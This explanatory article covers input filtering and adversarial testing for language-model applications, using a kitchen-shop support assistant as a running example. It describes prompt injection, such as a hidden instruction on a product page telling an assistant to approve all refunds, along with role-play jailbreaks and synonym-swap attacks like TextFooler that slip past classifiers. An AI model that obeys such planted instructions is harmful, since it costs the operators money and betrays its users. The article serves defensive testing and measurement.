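# Input filtering and adversarial-input testing for language model applications

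## Input filters, altered inputs and what a robustness test measures

An input filter inspects text before a language model acts on it, and may pass, flag, edit or block the text. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build chatbots, document tools and customer-support assistants on these models, and add filters because some people want to use the applications in ways the developers never intended. In adversarial-input testing, a tester alters an input that the filter handles correctly and checks whether the filter still gives the right answer. The robustness score is the share of altered inputs that the filter still handles correctly. Developers want this score to predict how the application will fare against real misuse, but whether it does depends a good deal on what the tester altered and what the tester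 counted as a failure.

### One message through a customer-support application

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop runs a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, in the NeMo Guardrails toolkit documentation, gives an order in which checks on such a message can run, and the shop's assistant roughly follows it.

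The message first goes to the shop's input filter, which has two parts. The first is a pattern-based screen, which applies written rules in the form of word lists, regular expressions (compact descriptions of a string of characters) and approximate matching that tolerates misspellings. The second is a guard classifier, a trained model that returns a label or a risk score. Suppose the classifier gives the kettle complaint a score of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer has set the alarm threshold at 0.8. Neither part raises an alarm, so the message passes through the filter.

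Next the application fetches documents that may help with the answer: the returns policy, the order record and the manufacturer's page about the kettle. Someone outside the shop wrote the manufacturer's page, so the shop needs a check at this step too. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter scans what the user typed separately from third-party material such as emails and web pages. For every request, it returns separate values for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. If a developer chooses "annotate" instead of "block", the developer gets a record of any detected attack, but the text still goes to the model.

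The application then combines its standing instructions, the documents and the customer's message into one prompt and sends it to the language model. The model writes a reply and a request to the refund tool. Another check tests whether the order exists and whether the refund is no larger than the price, an output check examines the reply, and the shop pays. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output checks are the most common kinds. Developers are presumably more likely to have skipped the checks on documents and tools, even though planted instructions enter through documents and do much of their damage through tools.

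The filter and the language model read the text separately and may interpret it differently. A written rule matches characters, not meaning. A guard classifier does better, but as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) points out, it has to be quick, so it is less capable than the main model. It may therefore miss an instruction wrapped in a puzzle or a role-play that the main model decodes and follows. A guard as capable as the main model would make every prompt slower and more expensive to process. This argument supports the claim that a weaker filter leaves a gap, which is narrower than the claim Red Hat treats as proven, that filters will always be vulnerable in this way. How often attackers find the gap has to be measured. A filter can also miss text that is no longer an attack, because garbling that keeps any rule from matching the text may also make it meaningless to the model.

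*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes a class of guards that inspect the model's internal features as it runs, without using a separate system to read the input. These are not input filters in the sense used here, because the model has already started processing the text.

### Attacks, edits and rates

Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. For example, the kettle page might contain a hidden instruction for any assistant that reads it to approve all refunds, and the shop's assistant might obey. Specialists call this form indirect because the attacker never writes to the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's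 system will score. Both attacks work because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with a form of query that never treats the user's data as an instruction. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, a customer might ask the assistant to play a character without rules and then ask the character for something dangerous. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security organisation's list of application risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes jailbreaks, which get around the model's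 safeguards, from injections, which exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. His distinction is more useful for testing because a filter built to catch jailbreaks could easily pass the hidden line on the kettle page. Refunds are the assistant's job, so its safety training gives it no reason to refuse.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, a tester swaps "dreadful" for "lousy" in an insulting message, and a shop's abuse classifier now labels the message polite. Programs such as TextFooler search for such swaps automatically. The search is much easier with score access, meaning that the tester can see the classifier's confidence scores as well as its final label. If a swap lowers the abuse score from 0.91 to 0.84, a tester with score access can see the drop and keeps the swap, but a tester without it sees the label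 "abusive" before and after, so the swap looks useless. Even so, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, reports that recent attacks on models whose workings the attacker cannot inspect typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The shop's customers may have less information than either tester, because they see only a reply or a refusal.

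The detection rate is the share of real attacks that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags or blocks. If the shop receives 10,000 messages in a week, 20 of them attacks, a filter that catches 18 has a detection rate of 90 per cent. If it also flags 100 of the 9,980 harmless messages, its false positive rate is only about 1 per cent, but 100 of the 118 flagged messages come from honest customers. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

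The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, and studies define that goal differently. Suppose testers send the shop 200 injections, of which 60 get past the filter and 6 lead to an improper refund. The attack success rate is 30 per cent if the goal is to pass the filter and 3 per cent if the goal is to get an improper refund. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that are not comparable or on measurements with low validity.

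### From spam filters to language models

Spammers and researchers were altering text to beat filters twenty years ago. Many spam filters of the time were Bayesian. They used past mail to estimate how likely each word was to appear in spam and in legitimate mail, then combined the estimates to classify a message. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. At a 2004 conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming reported testing added words against a filter called POPFile. When the words were random, 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. He then gave the sender feedback by including a remote image that showed whether a message had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Turning off remote images was enough to stop this attack.

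Results also varied with the filter and the test. In the same year Greg Wittel and Felix Wu got spam past one filter, SpamBayes, by adding 50 common English words, but the same method failed against another, CRM114. Critics objected that the test messages carried very little header information, which most real filters used heavily. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in 2005 that adding words typical of legitimate mail got spam through when adding random or common words did not, and that retraining the filter restored its ability to catch such spam.

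Researchers soon moved on from spam. Vassilev and colleagues report that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples by following a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. For images, the resulting changes could be too small for a person to notice. Text is harder to alter this way because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, and the altered sentence still has to mean what the original meant. Replacing words with near-synonyms is one way to address this difficulty.

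Filters in front of language models drew on both lines of work. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) presents programmable checks as a supplement to the behaviour a model learns in training, and urges developers to test them thoroughly before release. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a guard classifier that sorts the main model's input and output into categories the user specifies. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) covers other early systems, including OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text against the company's usage policy, and a model that sorted user input into five grades and withheld the response only at the grade "needs intervention".

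The shop's filter differs from a spam filter in a way that matters for testing. Messages that get past it go to another program rather than a person, and that program may ignore the attack or act on it.

### Three questions that a robustness claim can answer

The evidence behind a claim that a filter is robust or fragile may concern whether a small edit changes a classifier's label, whether the filter misses an attack, or whether the attack then causes harm.

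Most academic work has tested whether models assign the correct labels. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the standard measure, which counts a model as robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of adversarially modified test items. Automated attack experiments produce this figure, and human rating studies then check whether the altered text still has the property that made the original a fair test. (If "lousy" had turned the insult into a mild grumble, the classifier's new label would be correct.) The experiments are easy to repeat, and a poor score is reasonable evidence that the classifier is vulnerable. A good score is weaker evidence of robustness because, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

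Whether a filter misses attacks is a separate question, because attackers do not follow the tester's rules. A synonym-swapping program has to preserve a message's meaning and leave most of its words unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) observes that real adversaries need not make their changes imperceptible but do have to get through a whole pipeline, whereas researchers usually attack a model on its own. A synonym test can therefore allow fewer kinds of changes than a real attacker could make, while assuming more access to the model than the attacker would have.

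Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real web pages to steal passwords. The study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. These came from real attackers, who had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not optimisation. The sample excludes pages that the detector passed with confidence, so cleverer attacks could be missing from it. The alterations were also to images, not text. Evidence about what text filters miss comes from inspections of their rules, fixed test sets, whose inputs the tester chooses in advance, and red-team exercises in which attackers adapt to the filter's responses.

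The harm an input does after getting past the filter depends on what the application does with it. An insult that the abuse classifier misses does little harm, because it reaches only a language model. A hidden instruction on the kettle page can do little if the assistant only answers questions about opening hours, but it can cost money if the assistant issues refunds. David C measures an injection's impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the application's tools. Red Hat describes a similar design rule, that no assistant should combine untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems and the power to change things or send data out. With a jailbreak, the reply itself may be harmful, in which case the output check matters more than the limits on tools.

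The attacker's motives also matter. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and lists reasons their risk may be limited. Some would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal. Others were carried out by academics without malice, and it is unclear who else would attempt them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had already called for at least one motivating example from anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem.

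The shop's 200 injections show how the questions fit together. The chance that an attempt causes harm is a product:

P(harm) = P(filter misses) × P(model follows, given a miss) × P(action goes through, given that the model follows)

The filter misses 60 of the 200 attempts, the model follows 24 of those, and the check on the refund tool lets 6 through, so 3% of attempts end in a refund (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03). Suppose the developer then installs a guard classifier with a better robustness score, and misses fall from 60 to 30. Harm halves only if the 30 newly caught attempts include three of the six that led to refunds. They could include all six, which would prevent every refund, or they could all come from the 36 attempts that the model ignored, which would prevent none. Neither the robustness score nor the detection rate distinguishes these cases. Testers can distinguish them in red-team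 exercises by following each attempt through to the final action. Records from deployed systems can show which attempts people make and what results, and direct comparisons can test whether systems with better robustness scores also have less harm.

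## Automated attack experiments: how TextFooler generates test inputs

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms, as a simple baseline for attacking text classifiers. Researchers were still using it as a benchmark attack in September 2026, and later word-substitution attacks often reuse its parts.

TextFooler needs access to the classifier's confidence scores, but not to its design, parameters or training data. It searches for an altered text that the classifier labels differently from the original and that scores at least ε on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. No one reads the text during the search, so human raters are needed afterwards to determine whether its meaning has changed.

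### Ranking the words

Suppose the kitchen appliance shop also has a classifier that sorts messages into "complaint" and "other". A customer writes, "Delivery was late and the kettle arrived broken." The classifier scores the message 0.92 for "complaint" and 0.08 for "other".

TextFooler first has to find the words that the classifier relies on. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened message to the classifier and records the new scores. Write X for the message, Y for its original label and F_Y(X) for the score of that label. If the label is still Y after the deletion of a word w, the importance of w is the drop in Y's score:

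I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Without "late", the complaint score is 0.80, so the importance of "late" is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. If the deletion changes the label to some other label Z, the importance also includes the amount that Z's score has gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

Without "broken", the complaint score is 0.40 and the score for "other" is 0.60, so the label flips. The importance of "broken" is (0.92 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.08) = 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04. If every other word has an importance below 0.05, "broken" ranks first and "late" second.

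Some later accounts, including *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), leave out the second formula. With two labels whose scores add up to 1, this doesn't change the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label has to push Y's score below 0.5, which is a bigger drop than any deletion that keeps the label. With three or more labels, it can change the ranking. Suppose a news classifier scores a story 0.60 for sport, 0.30 for business and 0.10 for science. Deleting "goal" gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the label stays sport and "goal" has an importance of 0.25. Deleting "club" gives 0.42, 0.44 and 0.14, so the label changes to business. The full rule gives "club" an importance of 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32, which ranks it above "goal", but the first formula alone gives it 0.18, which ranks it below.

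After the ranking, TextFooler drops stop words (common words such as "the" and "was") from the list, because replacing one usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. The stop-word list in TextAttack, a free Python library that reimplements TextFooler and other attacks, also contains "not", "no" and "never", so the program cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing a negation. In the complaint, TextFooler drops "was", "and" and "the", but only after using a query on each. It has made nine queries so far, one for the original message and eight for the deletions.

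### Choosing the replacements

TextFooler now works down the ranking, starting with "broken". It finds replacements by means of word vectors, lists of numbers that place each word in a space where related words lie close together. Vectors learned from ordinary text tend to put "good" near "bad", because people use the two words in similar sentences. Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors that Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the word exceeds a threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

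Two filters narrow down these candidates. The first removes any word whose part of speech differs from the original's. The second substitutes each remaining candidate into the message and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the old and new versions into vectors. If the two vectors are too far apart, it removes the candidate.

Suppose six neighbours of "broken" pass the word-similarity threshold: "damaged", "shattered", "cracked", "fractured", "breakage" and "bankrupt". The first filter removes "breakage", which is a noun, and the second removes "bankrupt". TextFooler sends the other four versions to the classifier, which brings the count to 13 queries. The complaint score is 0.90 with "shattered", 0.88 with "damaged", 0.71 with "cracked" and 0.63 with "fractured". None of them flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "fractured", which gave the lowest score, and moves on to "late".

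Suppose three neighbours of "late" pass both filters. The complaint score is 0.58 with "delayed", 0.44 with "tardy" and 0.39 with "belated", so the last two flip the label. When several candidates succeed, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, even if another gives a lower score. If that is "tardy", the attack ends after 16 queries with "Delivery was tardy and the kettle arrived fractured", which the classifier labels "other". Most people would presumably still read this as a complaint, though an oddly worded one.

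The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It does not check whether "tardy" would have been enough without "fractured", so it can change more words than it needs to. It can also fail on a text where another combination of words would have worked. If it reaches the end of the ranking without flipping the classifier's label, the classifier counts as having withstood the attack on that text.

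### Where the code differs from the paper

Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, but their experiments appear to have used 0.5. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports the lower figure, and a comment in TextAttack's source code attributes it to an analysis of Jin and colleagues' released code and some empirical results. The same researchers wrote the 2020 paper and the TextAttack library, so the two sources are not independent. A lower threshold admits looser synonyms, which makes the classifier easier to fool but also makes the replacements more likely to change the text's meaning.

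TextAttack's developers also found a mistake in the sentence filter. The released code failed to divide by π when it converted the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity score. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore allowed an angle of up to half a radian, about 29 degrees. TextAttack uses 0.841 on the corrected scale to get the same effect. It also skips the sentence filter for any text shorter than 15 words. The complaint has eight words, so TextAttack would have kept "bankrupt" as a candidate and chosen it if it produced the lowest score.

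The paper's listing and TextAttack both compare each new version with the one just before it, so several small shifts can add up to a large one without any single step failing the check. TextAttack also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which is looser than the paper's rule. Jin and colleagues list a mistake of this kind in their error analysis, where a man with headphones who "is biking" became a man who "is motorcycle".

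### The original results

Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts at random from each of several standard datasets. Their main target was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that they trained further to label each kind of text. The figures below come from the paper's results tables because its prose gives slightly different ones in places, such as a fall in accuracy on Yelp from 95.6 to 6.8 per cent.

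| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News stories by topic (AG's News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

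Two older kinds of neural network were less accurate than BERT under attack on every dataset. In one short review, TextFooler reversed an older network's classification with subtle changes, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". BERT also did badly under attack on textual entailment, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on SNLI, an entailment dataset built from image captions, fell from 89.4 to 4.0 per cent.

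The same experiment can produce two attack success rates, depending on the denominator. Of the 1,000 short film reviews, BERT labelled 860 correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so TextFooler flipped 745. In their reevaluation, Morris and colleagues report this as a share of the 860 reviews BERT first labelled correctly, which is 86.6 per cent. The formula in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* divides by the whole dataset instead, which gives 74.5 per cent. Both rates are valid, but a reader comparing papers could mistake a change of denominator for a difference between models.

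To test how much the attack depends on which words it replaces, Jin and colleagues repeated it on the short reviews, changing the same share of words but picking them at random. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent when the program used its ranking to pick them. The program still chose each replacement by its effect on the scores, so even the random test is a poor guide to how BERT handles ordinary differences in phrasing. The 11.5 per cent accuracy means that a search with score access and a couple of hundred queries can nearly always find a version of a review that fools BERT, not that 88.5 per cent of reworded reviews would do so.

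The sentence filter had a smaller effect. Without it, accuracy on the short reviews fell to 6.2 per cent instead of 11.5, and the average similarity between the altered and original texts dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. In a review that compared a film to "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" with the filter on and to "mise" with it off.

An attacker without access to a shop's classifier might build a similar one, attack that and send the results to the shop. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving each model the altered texts that had fooled another. On the long film reviews, the attacks hardly carried over to BERT. Its accuracy was 90.9 per cent on unaltered reviews, 90.2 per cent on texts that had fooled one of the older networks and 87.9 per cent on texts that had fooled the other. The older networks lost more accuracy, falling from 89.2 to 74.9 per cent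 in the worst case. On entailment, BERT's accuracy fell further, from 89.4 per cent to 67.7 and 59.3 per cent on texts made against two other models.

Jin and colleagues conclude that texts made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best to other models. Their table gives little support for this. It has four cases where texts made against BERT and texts made against another model were used to attack the same third model, and BERT's texts were more effective in only one.

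### TextAttack and the related tools

By 2020 there were more than a dozen attacks on text classifiers, each with its own code, and researchers tested them on different models and samples. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits 16 of these attacks into four kinds of components that a tester can mix and match.

- The goal function decides whether an attack has succeeded. In the complaint example, success means that the label is no longer "complaint". For a translation program it might mean that every word of the translation has changed.
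- The constraints rule out unacceptable edits, for example words with a different part of speech or sentences that have drifted too far from the original.
- The transformation proposes edits. TextFooler's proposes the 50 nearest neighbours of a word.
- The search method decides which edits to try and in what order.

Six well-known attacks all aim to change the label, so they differ mainly in the last three parts. TextAttack's versions of all six also leave stop words unchanged.

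| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in synonym-tuned word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| PWWS | Synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database | None besides stop words and repeat edits | Greedy, by a weighted importance score |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses for a word or part of a word | Sentence similarity, at most 40% of words changed | Greedy, by word importance |
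| BAE | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| TextBugger | Inserted, deleted, swapped or substituted characters | Sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| Genetic attack | Neighbours in synonym-tuned word vectors | At most 20% of words changed, word similarity, plausibility to a language model | Genetic algorithm |

BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to find words that fit the gap, so their replacements may suit the sentence better than a dictionary's. A word that fits is not always a synonym, though. For example, "cold" could replace "delicious" in "the soup was delicious." The sentence filter has to catch such cases. In TextAttack, it requires a cosine similarity of about 0.94 for BAE but only 0.2 for BERT-Attack. Because the two attacks are otherwise similar, OpenAttack's developers adapted BERT-Attack's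 code for the BAE program in their own library. BAE also has variants that insert words as well as replace them.

The genetic attack, by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of altered texts (60 in TextAttack's version). It runs for up to 20 rounds and stops early if it succeeds. In each round it combines and edits the texts, favoring those that have lowered the original label's score the most. It can therefore find combinations of words that a greedy search would miss, but it needs many more queries.

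Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler had a 95.8 per cent success rate on entailment, compared with 70.0 per cent for the genetic attack. To find out why, Morris and colleagues used interchangeable attack components to give both search methods the same constraints, then attacked BERT on short film reviews. Under TextFooler's constraints, its greedy search succeeded on 91.1 per cent of texts with 77 queries each, and the genetic search on 95.0 per cent with about 3,226. Since the genetic search did slightly better under the same constraints, TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. Morris and colleagues then tightened the constraints to match human judgements of meaning and added a grammar checker. Success fell to 10.6 per cent for the greedy search and 12.0 per cent for the genetic search, a drop of about 80 points, compared with the few points between the search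 methods.

The choice of attack also affects the measured accuracy. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, tested a classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It labelled 93.6 per cent of unaltered sentences from film reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 40.2 per cent under TextFooler, 65.4 per cent under TextBugger and 70.3 per cent under BERT-Attack. Raman and colleagues used only TextBugger's word swaps, while the TextBugger in TextAttack's list changes characters, so two papers that name the same tool can run different attacks.

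Even a faithful rerun of an attack may give a different success rate. When TextAttack's developers compared their versions of attacks with published results, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on news topics was 79.5 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent implied by the original paper. On long film reviews, it was 100 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent, but the rerun covered only 100 reviews. The developers used their own trained copies of BERT, which may explain part of these differences.

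### Retraining on the altered texts

The obvious fix is to add the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, as Lowd and Meek did with spam. The evidence that this works is mixed. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT this way and attacked it again, its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent on short film reviews and from 4.0 to 8.3 per cent on entailment. TextFooler also had to change more words, but the retrained model still failed on most texts.

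Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment in their reevaluation, adding 7,382 of TextFooler's texts to the 9,595 original training reviews. They averaged over five training runs with different random starting points and found no significant change in robustness. Results vary a good deal between runs, so a single run can show a gain or a loss by chance, which may explain the disagreement.

A third experiment, in the TextAttack paper, used a small older network. The program replaced the training data with altered versions, rather than adding one batch of altered texts, and kept regenerating them as the model's weaknesses changed. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2 to 29.6 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.3 to 61.9 per cent. With that drop, a shop would misfile about 15 more of every 100 ordinary messages, and it might never face the attack.

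Changing how the classifier is built may repair this weakness with fewer resources. The usual method puts an untrained layer on top of a language model and trains both on labelled examples. Raman and colleagues instead added a phrase with a blank to each input, such as "This movie is ___", and trained the model to fill the blank with a word standing for the label. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy under TextFooler was 42.9 per cent with this method and 28.2 per cent with the usual one, and accuracy on unaltered text was no worse. Adding a simple form of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 52.2 per cent.

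Raman and colleagues looked for the cause by varying parts of the method. The choice of words for the blank hardly mattered, since "jack" and "jill" worked about as well as meaningful answers. Adding untrained parameters made the new method much less robust, and a model with no earlier language training gained nothing from the method. They infer that the weakness comes partly from the untrained layer and partly from the switch to a task unlike the one the model first learned. If so, some of the fragility that TextFooler exposed in 2019 came from the standard way of building classifiers at the time rather than from language models themselves.

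### What the queries cost

TextFooler needed 166 queries for a 20-word review and 4,403 for an 885-word news story, because it deletes every word once and then tries substitutes for many of them. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated that an attack with 1,000 queries on a commercial service would cost between 50 cents and a dollar. They also pointed out that so many near-identical messages would look suspicious to the system's operator.

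An attacker can reduce the number of queries by reusing results from earlier texts, which an ordinary attack discards. Li and Yang fitted a simple statistical model to the earlier queries to estimate which words were most likely to matter, so the program no longer had to test every word by deleting it. They also recorded the direction in which a successful swap had moved the word vector and tried synonyms in the same direction first. On long film reviews, this cut the greedy search from 1,134 queries per text to 404 and a version of the genetic search from 6,493 to 212.

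Li and Yang describe the overall saving as a factor of 3 to 30, but their table shows a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8 for the greedy search. The result still matters for defenders who plan to stop these attacks by limiting how many messages each customer can send. What an attacker learns from one text can let them attack the next with fewer messages, so a limit that looks safe for a single attack may be too high for a long series.

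### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use these tools mostly as fixed benchmarks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a new defence against TextFooler, PWWS and a third attack from TextAttack. According to the paper, newer attacks exist, but TextAttack has limited support for methods published after 2021. Using old attacks lets researchers compare a new defence with many earlier ones. However, its designers know exactly which attacks it will face, so a good score may show only that the defence suits those attacks.

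Other papers have used TextFooler, which dates from 2019, on new kinds of system. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses it, among other attacks, on language models that review scientific papers. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tests models that label the items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, without training on that network. In its main text attacks, a language model writes the replacements. Because a reader might notice some of those, *ZeroGAR* adds TextFooler as a subtler attack. TextFooler is its main word-level method, with BAE, PWWS and one other included for comparison.

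*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) modifies TextFooler for tweets by handling slang and misspellings first and ranking words with the model's gradients instead of deletions. Using gradients saves queries but requires access to the model's internals, which a classifier's owner has and most attackers do not. The variant is therefore better suited to a developer's own testing than to simulating an outside attacker.

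### Language models as classifiers

A developer in 2026 may use a zero-shot classifier instead of training one. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes how this works. The developer gives a general language model an instruction and a text, the model answers in ordinary words, and a program converts the answer into a label. The model may not return a confidence score, and without one TextFooler's ranking does not work.

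*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses only the model's labels, without a score. The program holds a few words of the text fixed, changes others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. If it stays the same in 18 of 20 versions, the fixed words are probably responsible for it. Liang and colleagues use the term "pivot set" for the smallest set of words that reliably keeps the label unchanged. In a review fragment about "one great character interaction", the program first selected "great", which was not enough on its own, and then added "character".

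Every random version requires a query, so the program has to limit how many it tests. It first skips texts whose label hardly ever changes when random words are blanked out. It then adds words to the pivot set one at a time, using most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Finally, it replaces the pivot words with neighbours from the same synonym-tuned vectors that TextFooler uses, choosing versions close to the original sentence and capping the share of words it changes.

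Liang and colleagues attacked BERT, Google's Gemma 3, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, allowing 100 queries per text. They tested Gemma 3 zero-shot and Qwen2.5 both zero-shot and after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The table gives the attack success rates.

| Texts | BERT | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
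| Business reviews (Yelp) | 9.7% | 39.8% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Questions by topic (Yahoo) | 39.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 46.2% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 47.5% | 62.2% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 15.5% | 34.9% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 30.6% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 29.6% |

Used zero-shot, Gemma 3 was easier to fool than BERT on all five datasets and Qwen2.5 on four, although both models are newer than BERT. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on every dataset, and it then did better than BERT on four of the five. A developer who relies on an instruction alone, without fine-tuning on labelled data, may therefore lose some robustness. However, these models are small by 2026 standards, and the results do not show how the largest commercial models would fare.

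The high success rates on the Yahoo questions call for some caution because the categories overlap. A question about paying for a school football trip, for example, could reasonably belong under education, sport or money. A model with no training on the dataset's categories may be so unsure between them that almost any edit changes its answer. That would be a real weakness in a sorting system, but it would have little to do with the quality of the attack. A control experiment also suggests that the choice of words contributed little to the attack's success. When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, success against an older network on short film reviews fell only from 50.6 to 46 per cent.

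The query budget matters at least as much as the model. On business reviews, TextFooler flipped 93.2 per cent of BERT's correct labels with score access and an average of 827 queries. The label-only search flipped 9.7 per cent with 100 queries. The two experiments used different constraints and different copies of BERT, and the label-only search changed far fewer words, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of score access. It does show that a success rate means little without the attacker's access and query budget. Applying these figures to guard classifiers, which researchers usually test on lists of real attacks, would require knowing both for the expected attackers.

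In all these searches, the words that most influence a label are often the ones that carry the meaning. For example, in the sentence "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", Liang and colleagues' program picked out "hard" and "resist". They count this as a success because changing those words destroys the positive sentiment. But if a swap does remove the praise, the experiment has recorded a correct answer as a failure.

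## Human rating studies: do the altered texts keep their meaning?

In 2019 Jin and colleagues had people read 100 short film reviews that the TextFooler program had altered to fool an older neural network and 100 entailment pairs that it had altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers with university-level education judged each set.

The judges first labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. Their labels for the two versions agreed on 92 per cent of the reviews and 85 per cent of the entailment pairs. They then compared each altered text with its original and called it similar (scored as 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The scores averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs. On a five-point scale for grammar, the altered texts scored about 0.2 points below the originals. These are good results, though with 100 texts the true agreement rate for reviews could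 plausibly lie between about 85 and 96 per cent.

Entailment probably did worse because it depends on exact meaning. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the first sentence says that a kid in a red hat is running, and the second says that a kid is running. The second follows from the first, but no longer does if the program changes its "kid" to "girl". The same swap would rarely affect whether a film review is positive.

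### Similar words or the same meaning

A year later, Morris and colleagues tested the same program and got much less favourable results. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them each original text next to its altered version, with the changed characters highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each text, and there were 100 texts for each combination of attack and dataset.

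Human raters gave TextFooler's texts an average score of 3.28 and the genetic attack's texts 2.70. Both averages were below the threshold of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

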